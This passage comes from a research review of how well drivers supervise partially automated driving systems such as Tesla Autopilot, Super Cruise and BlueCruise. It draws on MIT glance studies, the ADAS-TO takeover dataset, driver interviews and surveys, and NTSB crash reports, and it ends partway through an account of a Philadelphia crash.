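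The study's summaries differ in how strongly they state the finding. The abstract describes drivers as functionally vigilant "in all cases". The milder statement on the project's web page, that drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance", fits the evidence better. The forum thread *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot* quotes the web page.

Musk promoted the study on Twitter, and Niedermeyer responded with the most detailed criticism of it. He complained that Musk had quoted the paper very selectively and left out its warnings against sweeping conclusions about Autopilot's safety. If so, that is a fair complaint about Musk, but it doesn't affect whether the study was sound, and Niedermeyer did not blame the researchers for how Musk quoted them.

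His objection to the volunteers holds, because they don't represent Autopilot users in general. The project recruited partly through online forums, and he argued that enthusiasts and Tesla shareholders would want to make Autopilot look good. He gave no figures for how many participants owned shares, and it would be hard to keep up a performance for a year of commuting. But people who agree to have a camera pointed at their face while they drive may well be more careful than average. Enthusiasts might also trust the system too much, which could bias the results against Tesla.

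Niedermeyer's objection about screening and training mostly fails. He noted that the project checked some participants' criminal and driving records and trained them more thoroughly than a dealer would. The 2017 design paper describes this screening and training for people who borrowed MIT's cars for a month. They had about an hour and a half of instruction and at least 30 minutes of highway practice. The paper lists Volvo's and Cadillac's steering systems among the features they learned about, but not Autopilot. The Tesla drivers appear to have used their own cars, and the paper describes no such screening or training for them.

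Niedermeyer was right that Fridman had released the paper without peer review, which is a reason for caution when a result contradicts decades of research. Reviewers might have asked for a confidence interval, a softer abstract or a search for hazards that didn't lead to a disengagement. But the lack of review isn't a flaw in the data, and the paper lists its main weaknesses.

Niedermeyer also suspected the researchers of favouring Tesla, and he disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter. He cited their stated aim as part of his evidence. Fridman's project page, *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, says the purpose is to find out how people and AI can interact in driving in a way that is "safe and enjoyable". That aim does not presuppose that Autopilot is safe. In the introduction to *Elon Musk*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman says that Tesla's team offered him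 the interview after the paper came out, and that he kept full control over the questions and what he published. The later offer cannot show that the analysis was biased, though it does show that Tesla welcomed the result.

*Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, an episode of Niedermeyer's co-hosted podcast Autonocast, describes "considerable controversy" over a finding that "bucks all the existing research". Niedermeyer's article focused on who the drivers were and what the researchers wanted to find. Selecting cases through disengagements is the more serious problem, because it would remain even if MIT had recruited drivers at random and had no interest in the outcome.

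*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* assessed the timing of drivers' responses. A later paper from the same project, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, examined where drivers looked, using 290 disengagements that they initiated in non-critical conditions. Electrek reported a noticeable drop in attention with Autopilot on. Both results can be correct, since a driver can look at the road less and still take over in time.

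## Recordings of glances, hands and takeovers in ordinary driving

Researchers at MIT have measured how much more Tesla drivers look away from the road with Autopilot on than when driving manually. It is harder to tell from camera recordings whether those drivers are also less ready to take over.

### Before and after switching Autopilot off

*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers' behaviour just before and just after they turned Autopilot off. Off-road glances fell from 36% before the disengagement to 24% after it. In 33% of the events, the driver had no hands on the wheel.

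Some of the drop from 36% to 24% could come from changes in road conditions rather than from automation. People switch Autopilot off for an exit, a lane change or heavy traffic, all of which require them to watch the road.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), the same group followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways from the moment they switched Autopilot on. Glances downwards and to the centre console immediately rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Both then held steady until just before the drivers took over again.

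A vigilance decrement grows with time, so it can't explain a change that came at once and stayed level. The opportunity-cost theory explains it better, because the benefit of watching the road seems to fall as soon as the car starts steering. The 36% comes from a sample taken just before disengagement, when some drivers may already have returned their eyes to the road and their hands to the wheel to prepare to take over. They may look away more than that in the middle of a trip.

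### How the glance model works

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), the MIT researchers used drivers' glances around 290 highway disengagements to build a simulation. One part models how long a glance lasts, and another models where the driver looks next. Both are regressions that let each driver differ from the average. They are Bayesian, so they give a range of plausible values for each quantity as well as a best estimate.

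To simulate a stretch of driving, a researcher starts with the driver looking at the road and draws the duration of that glance at random from the distribution for Autopilot driving. The researcher then uses the model's probabilities to draw where the eyes move next (a mirror, the instrument panel or the centre console), draws a duration for the new glance, and repeats the process. After the simulated disengagement, the draws come from the distributions for manual driving.

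In the fitted model, off-road glances lasted longer with Autopilot on. Glances down or to the centre console were the most frequent and the longest, and 22% of them exceeded two seconds. These glances were mostly unrelated to driving. Drivers made fewer driving-related glances away from the road ahead, and their on-road glances hardly changed in length.

The Tesla drivers did not compensate for their longer off-road glances with longer on-road ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, a driver who alternates between three seconds on the road and one second off it looks away 25% of the time. If the off-road glances grow to 1.5 seconds, the share rises to 33%. The driver could bring it back to 25% by looking at the road for 4.5 seconds each time.

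The model simulates individual glances because the total time looking away is a poor guide to danger. In the motorway example from the first section, a single four-second glance can cause a serious crash, but two separate two-second glances are each too short to cause one.

The researchers offer the model as a reference for assessing safety and for setting design targets for systems that manage drivers' attention. An engineer could run a planned warning rule on simulated glances to see how often the warning would go off, or place hazards at random moments and count how many fall inside a long glance. That count would overstate the danger if real drivers look up when traffic ahead changes. All 290 disengagements were non-critical, so the model contains no information about how people look at a developing hazard.

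### When the car ends the automation

When the car itself ends the automation, drivers have far less choice about the timing. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023), studied 265 such cases. Fourteen people each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month. Its Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check which way the driver's head is pointing. The system disengaged about once every 21 miles, for reasons including construction zones and system faults. One driver had 52 disengagements and at least one had none.

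The team's conference paper, *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer), gives more detail on the 187 cases in which the video showed the driver's eyes and hands clearly. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before the automation disengaged and 21% of the time in the five seconds after.

Drivers' glances at the road dropped from 83% in the five seconds before the disengagement to 68% in the five seconds after, while glances at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. They were probably looking for the reason the system had stopped, or checking what was still on. In 89% of cases the adaptive cruise control was still working, so drivers had to take over only the steering. They also looked less at the centre console and their laps, which suggests that they stopped whatever else they were doing.

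Drivers' hands settled back on the wheel about 1.5 seconds after the disengagement, but their glances at the road only began to recover after 6.1 seconds. Timing only the hands would have made the takeover seem to end much sooner. The car's display may have contributed to the delay as much as the drivers did, since a message they could understand at a glance would give them less to look for.

Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for drivers with at least one hand on it. At 120 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Hand position may not explain the whole delay, because a driver who sees roadworks ahead may take the wheel early and also respond sooner. In all these cases the car announced that it was handing back control, so they can't show how drivers respond when the system fails without warning.

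### Getting used to the car

Most of the experiments on supervising used people new to the technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran a field trial to see how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to it. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. Once used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. People rarely take both hands off the wheel for long in manual driving, so the twelvefold increase is from a low base. Behaviour changed more with Pilot Assist than with adaptive cruise control alone.

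This growth over a month is compatible with the immediate change among the Tesla owners. A driver may take weeks to develop the habit of looking away and, once it has formed, look away as soon as the system comes on.

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a University of Utah study that combined experiments with everyday driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety funded it. The researchers gave cars to 30 people with no experience of partial automation, who commuted in them for six to eight weeks. Fourteen drove a Tesla, nine a Volvo, six a Nissan and one a Cadillac, from model years 2017 and 2018. The researchers tested them on two interstate highways before and after those weeks, driving manually and with the automation on.

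During the tests a device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and drivers pressed a button when they felt it. These are the average response times, in milliseconds:

| Road and mode | First session | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight interstate, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Straight interstate, automated | 476 | 439 |
| Winding mountain interstate, manual | 435 | 434 |
| Winding mountain interstate, automated | 483 | 479 |

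Strayer and colleagues interpret a slow response as a sign that the road is taking up more of the driver's attention. If so, beginners paid more attention when supervising than when driving. As they got used to the car, the extra delay under automation shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but hardly changed on the mountain road.

Slow responses can also be a sign of failing vigilance, which is how they were counted in the one-hour motorway study that McWilliams and Ward reviewed. The Utah team's drivers responded to the vibration fastest when parked, at 354 milliseconds, and were slower on the harder road, which favours the team's reading. But neither comparison involves a bored or drowsy driver, who might also be slow. Brain recordings showed no clear effect of automation or of the weeks of practice, so they did not settle which reading is right. A researcher was also in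 the car for both sessions, which could have kept people alert.

In between, cameras filmed the commutes without a researcher present. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and this did not change significantly over the weeks. Among drivers who received warnings, the rate ranged from about one every half hour to almost two a minute, and it rose over the study. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance to be silenced with a little pressure on the wheel.

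Strayer and colleagues interpret the rise as more relaxed monitoring. However, 29 of the 30 people drove cars that issued these warnings when they sensed too little force on the steering wheel. Only the Cadillac checked the driver's eyes. The warnings therefore mostly reflect a loose grip, and in the Volvo track experiments, keeping hands on the wheel did not clearly help drivers avoid the obstacle.

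### Compared with which manual driving?

The Utah team also dealt with a weakness in most naturalistic comparisons: people choose when to drive manually, and they tend to do so when driving is harder. In this study, drivers used automation less in congestion, bad weather or construction. Comparing automated stretches with the manual stretches that drivers chose may therefore confuse the effect of automation with that of easier driving conditions.

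To separate the two, the researchers picked a random day each week on which participants had to leave the automation off. They matched the weather with that of a normal day from the same week, and coders covered the automation display with painter's tape so that they could judge behaviour without knowing whether the system was on. The results depended heavily on the comparison:

| Behaviour with automation on | Against manual stretches that drivers chose | Against days with automation forbidden |
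|---|---|---|
| Visible signs of fatigue | More | No clear difference |
| Text messaging | More | No clear difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |
| Phone conversations | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| All secondary activities together | More | No clear difference |

Strayer and colleagues suggest that the demands of the road explain much of the pattern, because drivers on a difficult stretch both switch off the automation and put down the phone. They regard this as consistent with functional vigilance, and it fits the self-regulation part of the definition well. The definition also requires drivers to detect critical events in time, which the study did not measure.

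The lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that automation has no effect, because a study of 30 drivers could easily have missed a moderate increase in texting. Drivers texted and handled their phones more as the weeks went by, at much the same rate with and without automation. They may have relaxed in a borrowed car with a camera in it, or a habit that began with automation may have carried over to manual driving. Comparison with the control days can't show which explanation is right, because the same people had automation on the other days.

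The journal article *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) presents the same naturalistic results, from the same drivers, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

The choice of comparison affects the Autopilot figures too. The 24% after disengagement comes from stretches that drivers had just decided to handle themselves. Measuring a day of driving without Autopilot on the same road might have given a figure closer to 36%.

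### ADAS-TO: 16,446 takeovers

Glance studies like these involve a few dozen people at most. Wang and Zhou's (2026) ADAS-TO dataset contains recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. They made some of the recordings themselves in the Tampa area of Florida, and others come from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the clips, the manufacturer's own system was driving and openpilot only recorded. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment the system disengaged and combines video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead.

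Most takeovers had little to do with danger. In 60% of them, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou reviewed the clips and removed these and the unclear cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. The sorting took judgment, and team members who relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels 79% of the time.

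Drivers began to brake or steer before the automation switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so this order is weak evidence that drivers foresaw the need to take over. The order matters mainly for measurement, because a researcher who times responses from the logged disengagement will often start timing after the driver has responded.

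Danger often peaks after the driver takes over. Time to collision was lowest after disengagement in 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers made while closing on a vehicle ahead. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Simple physics accounts for much of this. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at a rate of:

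−1 + *sb*/*c*²

If the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 5 seconds. Without braking, that time falls by one second every second, and it starts to rise only once the deceleration *b* exceeds 8²/40, or 1.6 m/s². If a driver needs half a second to brake that hard, the time to collision will drop to about 4.5 seconds, even if they decided promptly to take over. The 78.5% therefore doesn't measure how many responses were late, or show that taking over made things worse, since nobody knows what the automation would have done next.

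Wang and Zhou's analysis shows that readiness includes the second or two after the driver acts. They estimate that half of the conflicts in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead were resolved within about 2.1 seconds of disengagement, meaning that the time to collision had recovered or the gap had stopped shrinking. About a quarter took more than five seconds. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the conflict would have ended in the 772 of 2,031 cases where the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead.

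Margins were usually wide. Across all takeovers with usable data on a vehicle that the car was approaching, the median lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds after. Wang and Zhou selected 749 takeovers for low margins, abrupt movement or strong reactions, and the tighter cases are among these. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. These drivers had much less time for a long glance, since their median lowest time to collision was 2.5 seconds, and for 40% it fell below 2 seconds.

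In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, a vehicle clearly visible in the video was missing from the logged data, appeared in it late or did not match it. These cases are the closest thing in ADAS-TO to silent failures, although Wang and Zhou caution that the recordings don't show which component was at fault. ADAS-TO has the same selection problem as the 2019 MIT study, so it can't show how often drivers missed such a vehicle altogether.

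### Do drivers step in when the gap closes too fast?

Wang and Zhou went beyond counting takeovers and compared them with occasions when drivers left the automation on. They began with 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and then followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds, and fitted a formula to the braking:

braking (m/s²) = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Looming here means the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second in the example above, the formula gives about 3.5 m/s², more than twice what is needed to make the time to collision rise. (The full formula also includes a delay of about a third of a second.)

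They then applied the formula to the period before takeovers. Starting from the automated car's actual speed and gap, they simulated one second of human driving and checked whether the real car ended up with more looming than the simulated one. They did this for 1,887 episodes in which an automated car was closing on another vehicle. Of these, 308 ended in a disengagement within three seconds.

Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the simulated human would have. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. At a gap of 40 metres, that increase in looming corresponds to an extra closing speed of just 0.4 metres per second. The measure improved predictions only slightly over those based on current speed and gap, so it does not reliably predict when a particular driver will take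 over.

This is some of the better evidence that supervisors in ordinary traffic respond to what the car is doing. If they took over at random or only for planned manoeuvres, their interventions would not depend on the gap in this way. But the analysis does not show what drivers who left the automation on were doing. They may have judged that the car would brake in time, or they may have been reading a message.

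The released clips have no video of the driver, so the same uncertainty applies to drivers who did take over. A driver who looked up late from a phone could have the same pedal record as one who waited for the car to act, as the Volvo drivers did.

### Do drivers choose quiet moments to look away?

Drivers can look away more and stay functionally vigilant if they do so when little is likely to happen. If the 36% and 24% are treated as shares of time, and hazards arrived at random, drivers would be looking away during 50% more of them just before switching Autopilot off than just after. To offset that, the moments they chose for looking away with Autopilot on would have to be a third less dangerous than the ones they chose in manual driving. If glances were also longer with Autopilot on, those moments would have to be safer still.

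There is evidence that drivers adjust their behaviour to the situation. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando analysed eye-tracker data recorded on real roads in cars with adaptive cruise control and a lane keeping aid. Drivers' glances depended closely on whether the automation was on, whether they were following another vehicle and how light it was outside. The Utah commuters used automation less in difficult conditions, and the 16 Tesla owners changed their behaviour as they approached a disengagement.

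None of this shows that the adjustment is large enough to keep drivers ready to take over. The Utah result concerns when people switch the automation on, a much coarser decision than when to glance at a phone. The Tesla owners may have looked back at the road before a disengagement only because they were about to do something they had planned. Of Autopilot drivers' glances down or to the centre console, 22% lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a quiet scene to change.

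How well the strategy works also depends on the hazard. Among the 749 critical cases in ADAS-TO, 122 involved a sharp curve and 69 a merge or some other change in the road's layout. Drivers can often see these coming and keep their eyes on the road. Another 82 involved a vehicle cutting in suddenly, which gives less notice. The 97 cases with missing or mismatched data are even harder to anticipate, because drivers can't tell from the road that the car has failed to register the vehicle in front, so they may judge the traffic correctly and still look down at the wrong moment.

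## What drivers say about how they supervise

In interviews and surveys, drivers can explain why they looked down at a phone. A camera can show the glance, but not whether they had first checked that the road was clear or had just assumed that the car would handle the situation. Interviews and surveys are also a good way to examine self-regulation, the second half of functional vigilance, because drivers can say where they expect trouble and what they do about it.

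### 103 Tesla users

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 people between February and June 2022, recruiting them through Tesla forums and groups on sites such as Reddit, Facebook and Discord. Their average age was 43, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Most (82%) had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, the test version of FSD, and the rest had only Autopilot. On average, participants had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta for eight. Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta testers, favouring people such as presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with a high score on its safety rating.

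The participants read the questions on their own screens and answered aloud over Zoom, for 78 minutes on average. One researcher then sorted the answers into themes and kept the themes that at least five people had raised. Each count is the number of people who mentioned something, and others may have done the same thing without mentioning it.

### Taking over before trouble

Drivers do describe taking over in advance. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, which analyses the same interviews, one driver switches Autopilot off before a freeway corner where they know the car's map is wrong, and back on after it. Others take over for tight bends, potholes and missing lane markings, or keep the automation off on roads they don't know. Some try each new software version on the same stretches of road, and one of them stops using a version that does badly there until the next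 update. Retesting helps drivers keep their knowledge of the system's limits up to date.

Other takeovers had little to do with safety. Drivers switched the automation off because they were in a hurry, wanted to enjoy driving or had a nervous passenger. One driver turned FSD Beta off near a woman with a dog, thinking that the car probably wouldn't hit her but might make an embarrassingly bad turn. An annotator watching a recording could easily have classed the takeover as anticipation of a hazard.

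Some of the takeovers may also have been unnecessary. A driver who always takes over before a difficult left turn never learns whether the car could have managed it, and so may wrongly believe for years that it can't. Drivers who overestimate the car also learn slowly, because they find out only when it fails and they notice.

One participant described facing the same decision as the Volvo test-track drivers. When traffic slows quickly, the car brakes later than this driver would, so the driver has to choose whether to wait for it. The driver brakes manually about 80% of the time, despite being "pretty sure it would stop," and otherwise relies on the car.

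### The same people with two systems

Thirty-one participants told Nordhoff and colleagues they were more ready to take over with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. One driver counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip with FSD Beta and said they couldn't look away for half a second. Another estimated their attention at 200% of normal with FSD Beta and 80% with Autopilot.

The MIT team gave two explanations for why its drivers stayed vigilant, that they had learned Autopilot's limits and that they often ran into trouble. The interviewed drivers had used Autopilot more than three times as long as FSD Beta, so they should have known its limits better, yet they were less prepared with it. That favours the second explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drivers used FSD Beta largely on city streets, where anybody would watch more closely, and some treated it as a hobby. One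 drove to random addresses in the evenings to look for mistakes. Another participant, who used FSD on long, empty highways, had nodded off.

Tired drivers made opposite decisions with the two systems. Several turned FSD Beta off because it needed too much attention, but others relied on Autopilot more. One felt safer with Autopilot at night because they feared falling asleep for a second or two. Lane centring may indeed keep a car on the road during such a lapse. But a sleepy supervisor is unlikely to catch a silent failure, and the automation may encourage tired people to make trips they otherwise wouldn't. Forty-four participants linked Autopilot to more long-distance travel, and one reported driving for 18 to 20 hours.

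### Misuse that drivers admitted

These are the main risky habits that participants described with Autopilot:

| Behaviour | People who mentioned it, out of 103 |
|---|---|
| Driving with one hand on the wheel | 63 |
| Using Autopilot on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 |
| Complacency, such as taking their eyes off the road | 46 |
| Over-relying on Autopilot, for instance when distracted or impaired | 22 |
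| Taking their hands off for longer than the system allows | 21 |
| Mind-wandering or falling asleep | 15 |

Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish knowing violations from misunderstandings. Some drivers attached weights to the steering wheel to fool its sensor, and better instructions would do little to stop them. But one driver used Autopilot on ordinary streets without realising that Tesla meant it for highways, and an explanation might have helped.

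Drivers who looked away often had a rule for when to do it. One took their eyes off the road for "a couple minutes", but only on a straight road with a long view ahead. Another spent 15 to 20 seconds answering an email on familiar roads. At 120 km/h, a car covers 500 to 670 metres in that time. These drivers were regulating themselves, but by a rule that allowed far more time than the 3.6 seconds available in the motorway example. (The second driver also used to read a newspaper on a phone in an ordinary Honda, so automation did not create the habit.)

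Familiarity with a road helps drivers only with hazards that stay in the same place, such as spots where the map is wrong. One participant was talking to a passenger on a road they had driven many times, looked up and saw a large block of Styrofoam ahead. Autopilot did not react, and the car ran over it.

Self-report also misses lapses that drivers don't notice. One participant was listening to music on a long highway drive when the car signalled and began to leave the highway. Thinking the automation had made a mistake, the driver switched it off, then looked at the map and saw that this was the right exit. In a log of disengagements, that would look like an alert driver correcting the car. The driver noticed the lapse only because the car began to exit. On an empty stretch, the driver would not have noticed a similar lapse and so could not have reported it to an interviewer.

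### Accepting responsibility

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed 99 of the 103 interviews. Meaningful human control is an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, and the paper divides it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to behave as the relevant people have reason to expect. Tracing requires at least one person to understand the system and accept moral responsibility for what it does.

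Since Tesla makes the driver responsible, Suryana and colleagues examined whether drivers said they stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Nineteen people clearly accepted responsibility, and the paper reports no opposing theme. One said they would lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. But a driver who accepts responsibility can still be too relaxed to prevent a crash, and answers about behaviour varied more. Twenty-eight people said their readiness to correct the car depended on which system they were using.

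The two analyses also show how much the counts depend on coding. Suryana and colleagues count 39 people who drove with both hands on the wheel and 13 who used one, while Nordhoff and colleagues count 63 who mentioned driving one-handed. Suryana and colleagues relied on answers to a question about whether drivers typically kept their "hands on the steering wheel at all times". Under "both hands", they quote one driver who simply answered "I do", which someone with one hand on the wheel might also say.

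To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues compared what drivers said about four safety features with Tesla's own descriptions. Drivers mostly praised blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. Automatic emergency braking had prevented collisions for some, but it had also braked for no reason or failed to respond to debris. No driver praised how a feature performed on an occasion when it had not worked as Tesla described. Drivers may therefore judge the features accurately, but they could report only the failures they had noticed.

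### Do owners treat the car as self-driving?

The Tesla interviews cover only enthusiasts of one brand. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) compares three brands, using a 2021 IIHS survey of about 200 regular users each of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

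Among these users, 53% with Super Cruise, 42% with Autopilot and 12% with ProPILOT Assist said they had at some point felt comfortable letting the vehicle drive itself without their supervision. Someone who had felt that way once on an empty road could truthfully say yes, so the figures don't show how many people routinely stop supervising.

The survey also asked what people did with the system on and off. These are the percentages who said that they did each thing at least sometimes:

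| Activity (system on / off) | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 44 / 18 |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54 / 12 | 22 / 10 | 44 / 19 |
| Keeping both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44 / 5 | 15 / 8 | 40 / 14 |

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of automation if owners, like the Utah commuters, tend to drive manually in harder conditions. However, many owners in the IIHS survey said they could do other tasks better with the system on. That belief, which a camera could not have recorded, gives them a reason to look away.

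IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing contributed to the differences between brands. Advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name "Autopilot" implies more automation than "ProPILOT Assist" does. The survey can't separate these influences from differences between the owners. About 60% of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, while a quarter of the Autopilot users were under 35. Two-thirds of the Autopilot users responded online, but 90% of the Super Cruise users were interviewed by phone. People may admit less to an interviewer, but that can't explain why Super Cruise users reported the most texting.

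Answers about very rare behaviour are less reliable. Among Autopilot users, 10% said they slept at least sometimes with the system on, but 6% said the same about driving with it off. Some may have meant nodding off briefly, and others may have answered carelessly.

### Mistaken beliefs about steering and hands

In a later survey, the IIHS group asked more directly about owners' knowledge. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, questioned 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan vehicles between August 2023 and March 2024. The survey included two hands-free systems, GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, but not FSD.

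The owners watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, then said how their own car would respond. Most owners of all four makes thought lane centring would stay on. It did in the Ford and Nissan systems, but it switched off in the Tesla and GM systems. A Tesla or GM driver who moved over to give a lorry more room might then relax their grip, expecting the car to resume steering, and nobody would be steering until they noticed.

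Many owners of Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist also believed they could drive hands-free for extended periods. Some owners of the hands-free systems believed they could not, which is a safer mistake. In the 2021 survey, fewer than half of the Super Cruise users said they at least sometimes took their hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds, although the system is designed for hands-free driving.

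The people in the later survey may have been better informed than most owners. To take part, they had to find three pieces of information on a picture of an instrument display, such as whether the system was helping to steer. About half of those who reached this test failed it. Some who failed may not have owned such a car, since the participants came from online survey panels, but others may have been owners who couldn't read their own display.

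Mueller and colleagues also showed the owners videos of overtaking a pickup truck and trailer that hugged the lane line or veered in and out of the lane. Ford and Nissan owners were more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would have their hands on the wheel while overtaking. A design that keeps helping while the driver steers may therefore encourage drivers to stay ready, though the owners were only predicting what they would do, based on videos they watched at home.

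### More aware of the traffic?

Of the 103 Tesla users, 47 said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings. They explained that they no longer had to keep the car centred, so they could watch other drivers and the neighbouring lanes.

The MIT glance recordings do not show this in Tesla drivers generally. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road ahead less often for driving-related reasons, such as checking mirrors. The recordings and the interviews involved different people, so the 47 interviewees could be unusually conscientious. Glances also don't measure understanding, and a driver might understand the traffic ahead better without checking the mirrors more.

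Drivers may also be wrong that noticing more helps them supervise, even if they do notice more. One said they could now read roadside signs they would once have ignored, and another passed the time by counting other drivers who were using their phones.

Drivers' accounts of how they change over time agree better with measurements. Strayer and colleagues filmed and surveyed drivers, and found that they grew more comfortable driving without closely monitoring the automation as they gained experience. This fits the rise in warnings over the same weeks, mostly about a loose grip, and the decline in attention in the IIHS field trial with Volvos. Drivers can notice that they have relaxed over several months much more easily than they can notice a two-second lapse.

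## Crash investigations and crash statistics

When a supervisor's lapse ends in a crash, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the lapse from the car's records. These investigations show in detail how supervision fails, but not how often, because crash files leave out every hazard that a supervisor caught. The 2019 MIT study has the opposite selection problem, since it mostly captured hazards that drivers had dealt with.

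### Two Ford BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives a detailed account of two collisions eight days apart in 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. It alerts the driver after they have looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and the alerts escalate if the driver doesn't look back.

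On 24 February, a 44-year-old man was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. The records give this sequence, with distances worked out from the car's speed:

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Event |
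|---|---|---|
| 29 s | About 970 m | Alert to look at the road |
| 12 s | About 400 m | Clear line of sight to the Honda begins |
| 8 s | About 270 m | Second alert |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | Driver looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | Driver looks ahead |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Driver looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Driver looks ahead |
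| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Driver looks at the screen |
| Last 0.2 s | Under 7 m | Driver looks ahead |

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second. The report also gives a figure of 0.4 seconds, which seems to be the longest single glance. If he braked as hard as in the motorway example, he would have had to start braking about 2.4 seconds before impact, when he was looking at the screen.

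A glance of 0.4 seconds can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly for someone who expects one. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. People could detect a hazard from less than half a second of footage when half of the clips contained one, but they missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of the clips did. Driving on a quiet motorway is much closer to the 1% condition, because hazards there are rare.

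The monitoring system classified this driver as attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It restarted its five-second count whenever it detected a forward gaze, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, and never get an alert.

The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The 14-second minimum is too high, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert came before that period. According to the records, he looked away for at least 10 of the 30 seconds. Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, so a sincere account can differ this much from a gaze record.

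He also had less time than the 12-second line of sight suggests. The NTSB says that on a lit road with sparse traffic, the main sign that the Honda was stationary would have been looming, the growth of its image as he approached. If people notice looming at about 0.003 radians per second, a commonly used threshold, he could have noticed it from about 140 metres. Hard braking would have taken 80 metres of that, leaving him 1.8 seconds to react. That is little time for an attentive driver, although the Honda's lights were probably on and would have helped. Steering around the Honda would have taken less distance than stopping. A woman driving an older car without cruise control reached it shortly before him and changed lanes in time, although she recalled seeing no lights on it.

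### The Philadelphia crash and alcohol

The second crash exposed a different weakness in the camera. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her Ford hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota that had broken down. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

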